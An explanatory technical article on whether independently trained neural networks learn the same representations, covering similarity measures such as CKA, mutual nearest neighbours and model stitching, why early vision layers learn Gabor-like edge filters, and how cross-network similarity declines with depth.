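# Which layers of independently trained neural networks learn the same things

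## What does it mean for two networks to share a representation?

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and outputs the results as a new list. These results are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron, or unit. In a network that classifies photographs, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score per category. In a language model, the input is text split into short pieces called tokens, and the last list holds a score for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce a loss on example data. The choice of loss is the training objective. Examples include naming the right category (classification), giving two altered versions of one picture similar activations (contrastive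 learning) and predicting the next token. Objectives like these apply to the final output and do not explicitly constrain the layers in between.

Networks that start from different random weights tend to arrive at similar activations, and the degree of similarity varies with depth. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own internals, incompatible with those of any other. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks have roughly the same internals. Universality, the recurrence of a feature or representation across independently trained models, is best treated as a matter of degree between these extremes.

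Some interest in this question comes from AI alignment research, where the natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has high-level summaries that a wide range of learners will converge on. If this is correct, many of the concepts inside a neural network should be ones that people already have or could learn, which would make the network easier to understand and check.

### Representations, and how two models can differ

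A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input. Across many inputs, the representation is the arrangement of those vectors as points in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the activations track, such as a vertical edge, fur, or text in French. Either a single neuron or a direction across many neurons may track a feature.

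Researchers must choose how to get a single vector per input from a layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, which produces a grid of activations. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) keep only the centre of the grid. A language model produces one vector per token. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) use the last token's vector. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) average over all tokens, because the last token alone gave no strong signal when they compared language models with vision models.

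Independently trained models differ at least in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and usually the order of the training examples. They may also differ in width (the number of neurons in a layer), architecture, training data or objective. They differ most when one model takes images and the other takes text. Such models share no inputs, so Huh and colleagues use Wikipedia photographs with their captions and treat each pair as one input.

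Two classifiers can give the same answers without sharing internal representations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes representational measures, which compare intermediate activations, from functional measures, which compare outputs.

### Why neurons do not line up

Shuffling the neurons in one layer of a trained network, and the next layer's incoming weights to match, leaves the network's function exactly the same. It changes only the neurons' positions, so neuron 17 might now do what neuron 52 did before. The random seed determines this order, so there is no reason to expect neuron 17 of one network to resemble neuron 17 of another. Bansal and colleagues point out that connecting the lower half of one network directly to the upper half of another fails even when the two networks differ only by such a shuffle.

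Two networks' representations can differ by more than the order of their neurons. The cloud of points can also rotate, so that each new axis is a mix of the old ones. Rotation preserves all the information and every distance between inputs, but it changes every individual neuron. The network's output can still stay the same. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) observe that multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Khosla and Williams (2023) make the same point in *Soft Matching Distance* using a term from neuroscience, the tuning curve, which is a neuron's response across a range of stimuli. A set of tuning curves determines the geometry of the cloud, but many different sets produce the same geometry.

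Any measure of similarity requires choosing which differences to count as trivial. Wolfram and Schein say they do not regard their own measure as the "correct" one.

### Measures from strict to permissive

Let X be a table for a layer of one network, with one row for each of n inputs and one column per neuron, and let Y be the same kind of table for a layer of another network on the same inputs. Each column has its mean subtracted. Kapoor and colleagues compare three measures. Computing each one involves finding a matrix M that brings YM as close to X as possible, and the measures differ in which matrices they allow.

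The permutation score allows only a reordering of neurons, so each neuron in one network is paired with exactly one in the other. This requires layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams remove that restriction with soft matching, which can split a neuron's weight among several partners. If the layers have N₁ and N₂ neurons, the weights must sum to 1/N₁ for each neuron in the first layer and 1/N₂ for each neuron in the second. Without these fixed totals, every neuron could be matched to its best partner even if others were matched to it too, and this looser rule favours wide layers. Khosla and Williams construct an example with two networks of three neurons and one of six, in which the small networks score 0 against each other but both score a perfect 1 against the large one.

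The Procrustes score compares the shapes of two clouds of activations, allowing any rotation or reflection, so the direction each neuron points in doesn't affect it. Researchers usually rescale both clouds to the same size first, so size doesn't affect the score either.

Linear regression allows any matrix. It fits each neuron of X as a weighted sum of the neurons of Y and reports how much of the variation the fit explains. Stretching or shearing Y doesn't change the score, so it measures whether the information in X is linearly available in Y. The score depends on direction, since Y may predict X better than X predicts Y. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With enough neurons, regression fits anything, so careful studies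 score it on held-out inputs.

Kapoor and colleagues interpret the permutation score as agreement between single neurons, the Procrustes score as agreement in geometric shape, and the regression score as agreement in information content. In their vision networks, regression scored only modestly higher than Procrustes, so most of the difference between two seeds was a rotation. Permutation scores were lower, but well above chance. To test whether any of this agreement depended on the individual neuron axes, the team applied a random rotation to one network of each pair and matched neurons again. For ResNet-18, a common convolutional classifier, the highest permutation score of any layer fell from 0.72 to 0.58. Rotation does not change the geometry, so the drop means that the two networks had partly learned the same neurons. Vision transformers showed no such drop.

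### CKA and mutual nearest neighbours

Another approach, which doesn't require matching neurons, measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each network separately, then compares the two tables of similarities.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, takes the inner product as the similarity of two inputs. In its linear form, with centred columns,

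CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their inner product in X times their inner product in Y. It is large when the same pairs are close in both networks. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the whole as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables.

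Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation leaves its CKA with another representation unchanged, but stretching it along a single direction changes the score. Directions along which the inputs vary a lot dominate the score, so CKA can miss a disagreement confined to low-variance but useful directions. CKA can also fall when the useful content is the same. Bansal and colleagues note that appending a thousand random, useless coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original.

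CKA also counts all pairs, including those where the answer hardly matters. Huh and colleagues doubted that two models need to agree on precisely how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates, and their early attempts with CKA had shown only a weak trend. They turned to mutual k-NN, which looks only at the k inputs nearest to each input:

mutual k-NN = (1 / nk) · Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)|,

where Nₓ(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in X, Nᵧ(i) is the set in Y, and the bars count the members that the sets have in common. A score of 1 means that every input has the same k neighbours in both layers, and 0 that no input has any in common.

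The measure ignores the order of the k neighbours, how far away they are, and everything beyond them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) stresses that two networks can agree on which points are neighbours without agreeing on the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) built versions of the measure that also require agreement on distance, and found that the tendency of more capable models to agree weakened as that requirement became stricter.

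### A small example by hand

Suppose five pictures pass through two networks, and the chosen layer in each has two neurons. The activations below are invented. Nearness is measured by straight-line distance, with k = 2.

| Input | Layer X | Two nearest in X | Layer Y | Two nearest in Y | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | dog, fox | (0, 0) | dog, fox | 2 |
| dog | (1, 0) | cat, fox | (2, 0) | cat, fox | 2 |
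| fox | (0, 2) | cat, dog | (0, 3) | car, cat | 1 |
| car | (4, 3) | bus, fox | (0, 5) | fox, cat | 1 |
| bus | (6, 3) | car, dog | (6, 1) | dog, cat | 1 |

For the fox in layer Y, the squared distances are 4 to the car, 9 to the cat, 13 to the dog and 40 to the bus, so its two nearest neighbours are the car and the cat. Across all five items, the two layers share 7 of a possible 5 × 2 = 10 neighbours, so mutual k-NN is 0.7.

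Rotating layer Y by about 53 degrees replaces each point (a, b) with (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The dog moves from (2, 0) to (1.2, 1.6) and the fox from (0, 3) to (−2.4, 1.8). The first neuron, which used to respond only to the dog and the bus, now responds to everything except the cat. The squared distance from fox to dog is 3.6² + 0.2² = 13, as before. The rotation preserves all the other distances too, so the neighbours are the same and the score is still 0.7.

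Stretching, by contrast, can change the score. Multiplying the second neuron of the original layer Y by ten makes the car and the bus the fox's neighbours. The total of shared neighbours falls to 5, and the score to 0.5. A linear regression from Y to X would give the same fit before and after the stretch.

Whether 0.7 is a high score depends on what two unrelated layers would score by chance. If the layers are unrelated, each of the other n − 1 inputs is among a given input's k neighbours in Y with probability k/(n − 1), so on average a share k/(n − 1) of its neighbours in X will also be neighbours in Y. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is the chance value of mutual k-NN whatever the width of the layers. Here it is 2/4 = 0.5, so 0.7 from five inputs is weak evidence of similarity. With the 1,024 image–caption pairs and k =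 10 used by Huh and colleagues, chance is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, and a score of 0.1 would be about ten times the chance value. The formula also explains why, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) observes, the score automatically rises to 1 as k approaches the sample size. Because the chance value depends on k and n, scores computed with different values of either can't be compared directly.

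Scores from different measures aren't comparable either. The ten activations per layer that scored 0.7 on the neighbour measure give the original layers X and Y a linear CKA of 573.8 / (34.95 × 35.13), or about 0.47. CKA's chance value is also harder to keep track of, because it rises with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs.

### Model stitching

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small trainable layer, usually linear, while both networks stay frozen. The stitching penalty is the increase in error over the intact network that supplied the upper layers. A small penalty means the upper layers can use the first network's representation.

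Stitching measures only the final error, so it is unaffected by anything in a representation that the task does not need, such as the thousand useless coordinates that affect CKA. It can therefore find agreement where CKA finds little. When Bansal and colleagues compared supervised networks with self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9, yet the stitched networks lost at most about 5% in accuracy. A small loss in accuracy shows that one representation can be used in place of another, but not that the two are the same. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a late layer of one small network could often feed a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer finds some other input that happens to work, rather than reproducing what the receiving layers normally get.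 *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) likewise warns against defining similarity purely by function.

### Depth profiles and similarity matrices

Each of these measures compares one layer with one other layer, so researchers repeat the comparison at many depths to see how agreement changes through a network. Relative depth is a layer's position divided by the number of layers, so that 0 is the input end and 1 the output end. A depth profile plots the similarity between independently trained models against relative depth. It is easy to draw for two networks of the same architecture trained from different seeds, since layer 5 of one has an obvious counterpart in the other. It is useful to compare the profile with the untrained baseline, which is the same curve for randomly initialised networks. This baseline can be high near the input because, as Kapoor and colleagues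 explain, even an untrained network's early layers compute something close to a linear function of the image.

The similarity matrix is more informative for models with different numbers of layers, because their layers have no obvious one-to-one pairing. It has a row for each layer of model A and a column for each layer of model B, and each cell holds the similarity of that pair. If the highest values form a diagonal ridge from the corner where both models begin to the corner where both end, each layer of A is most similar to the layer of B at about the same relative depth, and the two models pass through much the same sequence of representations. If the matrix instead has a large block of uniformly high values, many layers hold nearly the same representation, and the match does not single out any depth. Even when a ridge runs the whole length of the matrix, its values can fall steadily towards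 the output, and the depth profile shows that decline.

Wolfram and Schein passed 2,048 web texts through Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, language models that Meta and Google trained separately, and looked up the ten nearest neighbours of a text about ice climbing at different layers. Layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma shared seven of the ten neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. High values between corresponding layers and low values elsewhere make a diagonal.

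Some similarity measures can fail to show that corresponding layers match. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different seeds and checked how often a layer's best match in another copy was its counterpart. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at best 10.6% with canonical correlation analysis, an older method that disregards all invertible linear changes. If a matrix of layer similarities lacks high values along its diagonal, the cause may therefore be the measure rather than the networks. Some studies also reduce the matrix to its largest value, which discards the information about depth and inflates the score as the number of layer pairs grows.

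### Same filters, same geometry, same concepts

The claim that networks "learn the same things" can have any of three meanings, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Two networks have the same filters if their individual neurons match, so that each edge detector in one has a counterpart in the other. Permutation and soft matching test for this. In the first layer of a vision network, one can also compare the filters by eye, since each neuron's weights form a small picture. Khosla and Williams display the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, next to the same filters after a random rotation. Each rotated filter is a blend of all 64 originals. The rotation preserves the layer's geometry, so Procrustes and CKA would give the two sets a perfect score even though they have almost no filters in common.

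Two networks can also be compared by geometry, meaning how the points that represent their inputs are arranged. Networks that agree on all the distances between points must also agree on which points are neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. Gröger and colleagues find that vision and language models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours as the models become more capable, but find little sign of the same trend for distances.

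The claim about concepts is that both networks organise their inputs by the same high-level properties, such as being a dog or being sarcastic. None of the scores above tests this directly, because each is computed from unlabelled points. When Wolfram and Schein read the neighbours of the ice-climbing text that Llama and Gemma shared at the earlier pair of layers, the texts had little to do with climbing or with one another, but many ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter. The two companies' models had the same local geometry there, possibly because of a stock phrase rather than a shared concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about concepts, so a high similarity score supports it only alongside an explanation of which properties of the inputs produced the score.

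## Why do the first layers of vision networks learn edge detectors?

The clearest cases of different networks learning the same filters come from the first layer of image models. AlexNet has 96 first-layer filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that the trained filters were striped patterns of many orientations and widths, along with coloured blobs. The network was split across two graphics processors that exchanged data only at certain layers. One processor's filters came out mostly colourless and the other's mostly coloured. This division appeared in every run, whatever the initial weights, although the two processors sometimes swapped roles.

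*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) describes striped first-layer filters as a known outcome in a wide range of settings, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says they often appear regardless of the training task. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) lists similar filters in models trained to classify images or predict the next step of a sequence, and in the primary visual cortex of cats, monkeys and mice.

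### The Gabor filter

The usual mathematical description of these striped patterns is the Gabor filter, a wave that fades out with distance from its centre. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the formula as

G(x, y) = A · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos((2π/λ)(x cos θ + y sin θ) − φ).

Here x and y are pixel positions measured from the centre, and A sets the overall strength. The exponential is the Gaussian envelope, and σ sets its width. The cosine is a wave with wavelength λ in pixels, direction θ and phase φ. A filter with φ = 0 has a stripe down the middle and responds best to a line, while one with φ = π/2 has a dark side and a bright side and responds best to an edge. The filters in that paper mostly had λ = 5.66 and σ = 2.201, at four orientations 45 degrees apart.

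A smaller filter of roughly the same proportions is easy to compute by hand. Let A = 1, σ = 1.5, λ = 4, θ = 0 and φ = π/2, on a grid of 5 × 5 pixels. The wave becomes sin(πx/2), which is −1 at x = −1, 1 at x = 1 and 0 in the other three columns. The envelope shrinks the weights towards the top and bottom:

| | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = ±2 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
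| y = ±1 | 0 | −0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| y = 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

If the image is black (0) to the left of the centre and white (1) from the centre rightwards, the response is the sum of the positive weights, 0.80 + 2 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.33 = 2.74. If the edge is horizontal, with black above and white below, the response is 0 because the two non-zero weights in each row multiply the same brightness and cancel. A diagonal edge through the centre, with the pixels on the boundary half bright, gives a response of 1.44.

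The response also depends on position and scale. Moving the vertical edge two pixels to the right puts both non-zero columns over black pixels, so the response drops to 0. Stripes one pixel wide also give 0, because the columns at −1 and 1 then have the same brightness. Vision scientists call such a filter oriented, localised and bandpass (selective for a range of stripe widths).

Swapping black and white changes the response to −2.74. AlexNet, like many later networks, then sets negative values to zero, so this filter alone would not detect the reversed edge.

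### From edges to curves in InceptionV1

Gabor filters tend to come in pairs with opposite signs, which solves this problem, and the next layer can combine them. The best-documented example is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Interpretability researchers sorted the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families. For each neuron, they considered an artificial image that activates it strongly, the dataset photographs that activate it most, the weights that connect it to the layer below, and how the layer above uses it. They studied some neurons in detail and spent a few minutes on others.

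| Layer | Some of the families |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor filters, colour-contrast detectors |
| 2 | Complex Gabors, more tolerant colour-contrast detectors |
| 3 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 | Curves, small circles, triangles, boundaries between fine and coarse texture, absence of colour |
| 5 | Object boundaries, spirals, fur with a parting, crude heads |

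A colour-contrast detector responds to a change between nearly complementary colours, such as blue to yellow. A complex Gabor adds up several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs with opposite signs, so it responds to an edge whichever side is darker and tolerates small shifts in position. Neurons in later layers combine short straight segments into tiny curves, and curves into circles. The fur detectors probably exist because ImageNet, the network's training dataset, contains many dog photographs.

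The first layer of every vision model these researchers had examined consisted mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. Those in InceptionV1 were messier than most, perhaps because the network predates some modern training methods and the training signal reached its early layers poorly. The researchers were more surprised that families of detectors beyond the first layer, such as curve detectors, also seemed to recur in other networks.

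The second observation is weaker evidence than the first. It depends on people recognising the same family in two networks, and the researchers warned that they had chosen many of their categories for convenience. They also left open how far the same families form across models. The rotation test by Kapoor and colleagues gives some independent support because it showed that two copies of ResNet-18 share individual neurons, though it does not identify which ones.

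### Shifts and waves

One explanation for striped filters is that photographs have much the same statistics everywhere in the frame. The covariance of two pixels, which measures how their brightness varies together, therefore depends only on the offset between them. The eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are waves, which look like stripes when displayed as images.

A ring of four pixels, with pixel 4 next to pixel 1, shows why. Let each pixel have variance 1, let neighbours have covariance 0.6 and let opposite pixels have covariance 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) The covariance matrix C has the rows

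(1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6)
(0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.3)
(0.3, 0.6, 1, 0.6)
(0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 1).

Each row is the previous row moved one place along. An eigenvector of C is a pattern that C rescales without otherwise changing it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying it by the first row gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, by the second 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, by the third −0.7 and by the fourth 0. The result is 0.7 times the original pattern. The full set is:

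| Eigenvector | Cycles around the ring | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.7 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1, shifted by one pixel | 0.7 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0.1 |

All four are waves sampled at four points. The same holds for a ring of any size N. Let c(d) be the covariance of two pixels d places apart, and write a wave with k cycles as e^(2πikx/N), whose real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine. Applying the covariance matrix to it, and substituting y = x + d, gives

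Σ_y c(y − x) · e^(2πiky/N) = [Σ_d c(d) · e^(2πikd/N)] · e^(2πikx/N).

The bracket does not depend on x, so the result is the same wave multiplied by a constant. The argument requires only that c depend on d alone, so the values of the covariances affect the eigenvalues but not the waves. In two dimensions, each wave also has an orientation.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, note that PCA on images whose statistics are the same at every position therefore produces waves that fill the whole patch. This explains stripes and selectivity to stripe width, but not localisation, because none of the waves fades out.

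The covariance does not single out waves unless the learner has another reason to prefer them. Bell and Sejnowski point out that many different sets of filters remove all the correlations between outputs. PCA yields one such set, in which the filters are at right angles to one another. If the matrix of filters must instead be symmetric, each filter becomes a spot one pixel wide with a surround of opposite sign.

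Covariances also don't capture the phase alignment that produces an edge. A sharp step is a sum of waves of many frequencies whose phases line up at one point, and the covariance records only the strength of each frequency. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, showed this with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated a new image that matched the original's statistics for all pairs of pixels within a radius of eight pixels, and the lines did not reappear. A second image, matched on the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks, did contain short oriented lines. Capturing oriented structure requires the joint statistics of at least three pixels.

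### Sparse codes and independent components

The missing localisation came from methods that use these higher-order statistics. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), modelled each image patch I as a weighted sum of patterns bᵢ with coefficients aᵢ. They chose both to minimise a cost of the form

Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ)² + β · Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

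The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the patch, and the second penalises codes that spread activity over many coefficients. The constant β sets the balance between them. One choice for S was log(1 + a²), which gives the code (1, 0), with everything in one coefficient, a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69. The code (0.71, 0.71) has the same total energy but a penalty of 2 log 1.5 ≈ 0.81. Minimising the sum of the two terms therefore favours patterns that let a few coefficients describe each patch.

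They trained 192 patterns without labels on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Nearly all the patterns became localised, oriented and bandpass, and together they covered the full range of positions, orientations and scales. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with roughly 1.5 for simple cells, the orientation-selective neurons of the primary visual cortex.

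Bell and Sejnowski reached a similar result with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. They applied it to 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four greyscale images of natural scenes, such as trees and leaves, and obtained mostly localised edge filters. Different random starting weights gave qualitatively similar filters. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* later found filters fairly similar to ICA's using a third kind of unsupervised model, so the result does not depend on one algorithm.

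ICA and sparse coding prefer edge filters because both methods favour outputs that are far from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and edges are strong but uncommon. A small edge filter responds near zero at most positions and strongly at a few. A wave across the whole patch picks up a little from many unrelated structures, and sums of many unrelated quantities tend towards a Gaussian. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) argues that such sparse responses are plausible for remote-sensing and medical images as well as everyday photographs, since all three contain edges at several scales.

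The size of the gain from oriented filters in efficient coding is less certain. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) observed in *Natural Image Coding in V1* that earlier estimates of how much more redundancy a coder removes by going beyond pairwise correlations ranged from insignificant to more than 100%. Efficient coding of greyscale scenes also leaves colour-contrast detectors unexplained.

The approach extends a little past the first layer. *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels* (Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer, 2005) applied ICA to the outputs of simulated complex cells, which resemble InceptionV1's complex Gabors. The resulting features combined several frequency bands at the same place and orientation, as a real edge does.

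### Why a classifier finds them too

An image classifier is trained to minimise classification error. Its loss contains no term for sparsity or independence, so the similarity between its filters and those learned by ICA needs a separate explanation.

In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) measured the excess kurtosis of first-layer filter responses in AlexNet, DenseNet121 and ResNet18 during training on ImageNet. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and positive when most values lie near zero with occasional extremes. The kurtosis began near 0, rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, then levelled off. In AlexNet, recognisable Gabor filters appeared during the rise and sharpened afterwards. The timing suggests that classifiers pick up the same non-Gaussian structure that ICA finds, but it does not establish that this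 structure causes the filters to form.

*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) gets closer to a cause with a simplified model. Its networks learned to distinguish two classes of signal that differed in how far correlations extended along the signal. They were trained with squared error, and nothing encouraged sparse activity. The filters did not become localised when the signal values followed a Gaussian distribution, but each filter shrank to a small region when the values were pushed towards −1 and 1, which gave the signal flat stretches with sharp jumps. The correlations could be nearly the same in both cases, so the difference came from higher-order statistics.

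Lufkin and colleagues predicted that localisation would fail for elliptical distributions, including strongly non-Gaussian ones with high kurtosis, and their simulations matched this prediction. Their equations describe a single neuron early in training on idealised data, so they may not apply to a full network learning from photographs.

Training must also be able to find these directions with a realistic amount of data. In an artificial problem with one non-Gaussian direction hidden among d dimensions, Ricci and colleagues prove that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of d⁴ examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can succeed with about d² if the loss is suitably smoothed. On ImageNet patches, FastICA also succeeded with about d² examples, which the team attributes to real images being strongly non-Gaussian.

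### What invariance requires

Marchetti and colleagues offer an explanation that does not use image statistics. They prove that if a certain kind of network gives the same output when any transformation in a group is applied to its input, its weights must be the Fourier waves of that group, up to a linear change. For shifts around a ring, these are ordinary waves.

The proof is short for a single neuron with complex weights W whose output is a function of the weighted sum of its inputs. Shifting the input one step around the ring has the same effect on that sum as shifting the weights one step the other way. If the output is invariant, W and its shifted copy therefore compute the same function. The theorem assumes that two weight vectors of equal length can compute the same function only if one is the other multiplied by a complex number u of size 1. Each weight must then be u times its neighbour.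 After N steps around the ring we return to the first weight, so u^N = 1. This means u = e^(2πik/N) for some integer k, so the weights form a wave with k cycles.

On the four-pixel ring, suppose the output is the squared magnitude of the weighted sum of the pixels. With the wave weights (1, i, −1, −i), the signal (1, 1, 0, 0) gives |1 + i|² = 2, and the shifted signal (0, 1, 1, 0) gives |i − 1|² = 2. With the weights (1, 1, 0, 0), which do not form a wave, the same two signals give 4 and 1.

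The argument explains why unrelated systems could learn the same features if they have to ignore the same transformations. It applies to shifts and to other groups of transformations, such as rotations. Waves that fill the whole input do occur in networks whose task wraps around, such as modular arithmetic, where numbers return to zero after reaching a maximum.

The theorem fits networks trained on photographs less well. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks rarely use complex weights, that it is unclear how many kinds of network satisfy the assumption about equal functions, and that localised filters such as Gabors fall outside the theorem. Like the covariance argument, the invariance argument accounts for waves but not for their confinement to a small area. The best available explanation for that confinement is the sharp, sparse structure of natural images.

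### Where the pattern breaks down

If image statistics produce edge filters, images with different statistics should produce different filters. Olshausen and Field tested this in 1996 with artificial images. Their algorithm learned single pixels from images made of a few randomly chosen bright or dark pixels, gratings from images made of a few full-width gratings, and Gabor patterns from images made of Gabor patterns. Edge detectors may therefore reflect a property that most photographs share, so finding them in different networks is not enough to infer that the networks also share high-level concepts.

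Training on photographs does not always produce edge detectors, either. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared four learning rules on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide. The first-layer filters were patches of opposing colours rather than oriented stripes. The study measured how Gabor-like each filter was by dividing the highest peak in its frequency spectrum by the spectrum's average. Filters scored 1.99 ± 0.52 after standard training and 1.73 ± 0.45 with random initial weights, so the two ranges largely overlapped. The untrained network's activity also matched recordings from human primary visual cortex slightly better than the trained network's did, so resemblance to the brain is a poor test of whether a network has learned edge filters.

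First-layer filters can depend on the training signal as well as the images. *The Shape of Events* (2026) trained versions of ResNet-34, a convolutional classifier, to imitate a model that used input from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full frames. The version that learned only from that model's outputs developed smoother, more Gabor-like filters across its 64 first-layer channels. In a version that also trained on the ordinary class labels, the correlations within first-layer filters stayed close to the baseline.

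A typical vision transformer cuts the image into separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels and multiplies the 768 colour values in each patch by a single matrix. Whereas a convolutional filter slides across the image in small steps, a transformer filter applies only once per patch, so an edge may fall anywhere inside the filter's area. AlexNet also sets each filter's negative responses to zero, so mixing its filters together would change what the layer computes. The standard transformer has no such step directly after the patch matrix, and later layers can largely undo a rotation of the filters. There is therefore less reason to expect any single transformer filter to be a clean edge detector, even if the whole set retains the information about edges. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that rotating a vision transformer's neurons did not reduce their match with those of another.

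"Gabor" may not be the best name even for the filters that do detect edges. Earlier work grouped millions of filters, from all layers of networks that filter each channel separately, into a few classes that resemble Gaussians and their derivatives. The first derivative of a Gaussian has one dark side and one bright side, like the small filter computed above, but no more stripes however large it is. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaced the learned filters in ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network which also filters each channel separately, with idealised versions of these shapes, and the network performed almost as well.

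## How does similarity between vision networks change with depth?

When two vision networks differ only in random seed, their representations are usually most similar near the input and less similar towards the output. Even so, the deep layers of trained networks resemble one another far more than those of untrained networks do. The decline looks steeper when comparing single neurons, which match poorly in deep layers, than when comparing the average representation of each category, which matches well.

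### Neurons with and without a counterpart

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from different random weights, using a version of AlexNet without its split between two processors. Each network classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. For each neuron in one network, they looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They also tried to predict each neuron's activations from a weighted sum of the activations of all the neurons in the other network's layer.

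| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 | Error of the weighted-sum prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.48 |

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Correlations also varied widely in the other layers, so only some features recur from seed to seed.

A neuron can lack a counterpart even when both networks represent the same thing. Li and colleagues give the example of one network using six filters to cover the variation among faces while another uses five. One of the six then has no counterpart, although both sets span the same subspace. To look for such cases, they predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, about 4.7 neurons were enough to predict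 one neuron in the first layer, and about 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but have different axes within them.

The evidence for that conclusion comes from the first two layers. When the penalty was strong enough to remove almost all the weights, the error was about 0.5 in every layer. The errors of 0.43 to 0.48 in layers 3 to 5 are therefore only a little better than making no prediction. The team did not know whether the representations in those layers really differed or the fitting had failed.

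### Corresponding layers and the effect of width

Comparing the geometry of layers shows more agreement between networks than matching neurons does. Using linear CKA, Kornblith and colleagues almost always matched a layer with its counterpart in a network trained from another seed. As they increased the number of channels per layer, CKA between seeds rose towards 1, and it levelled off at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones.

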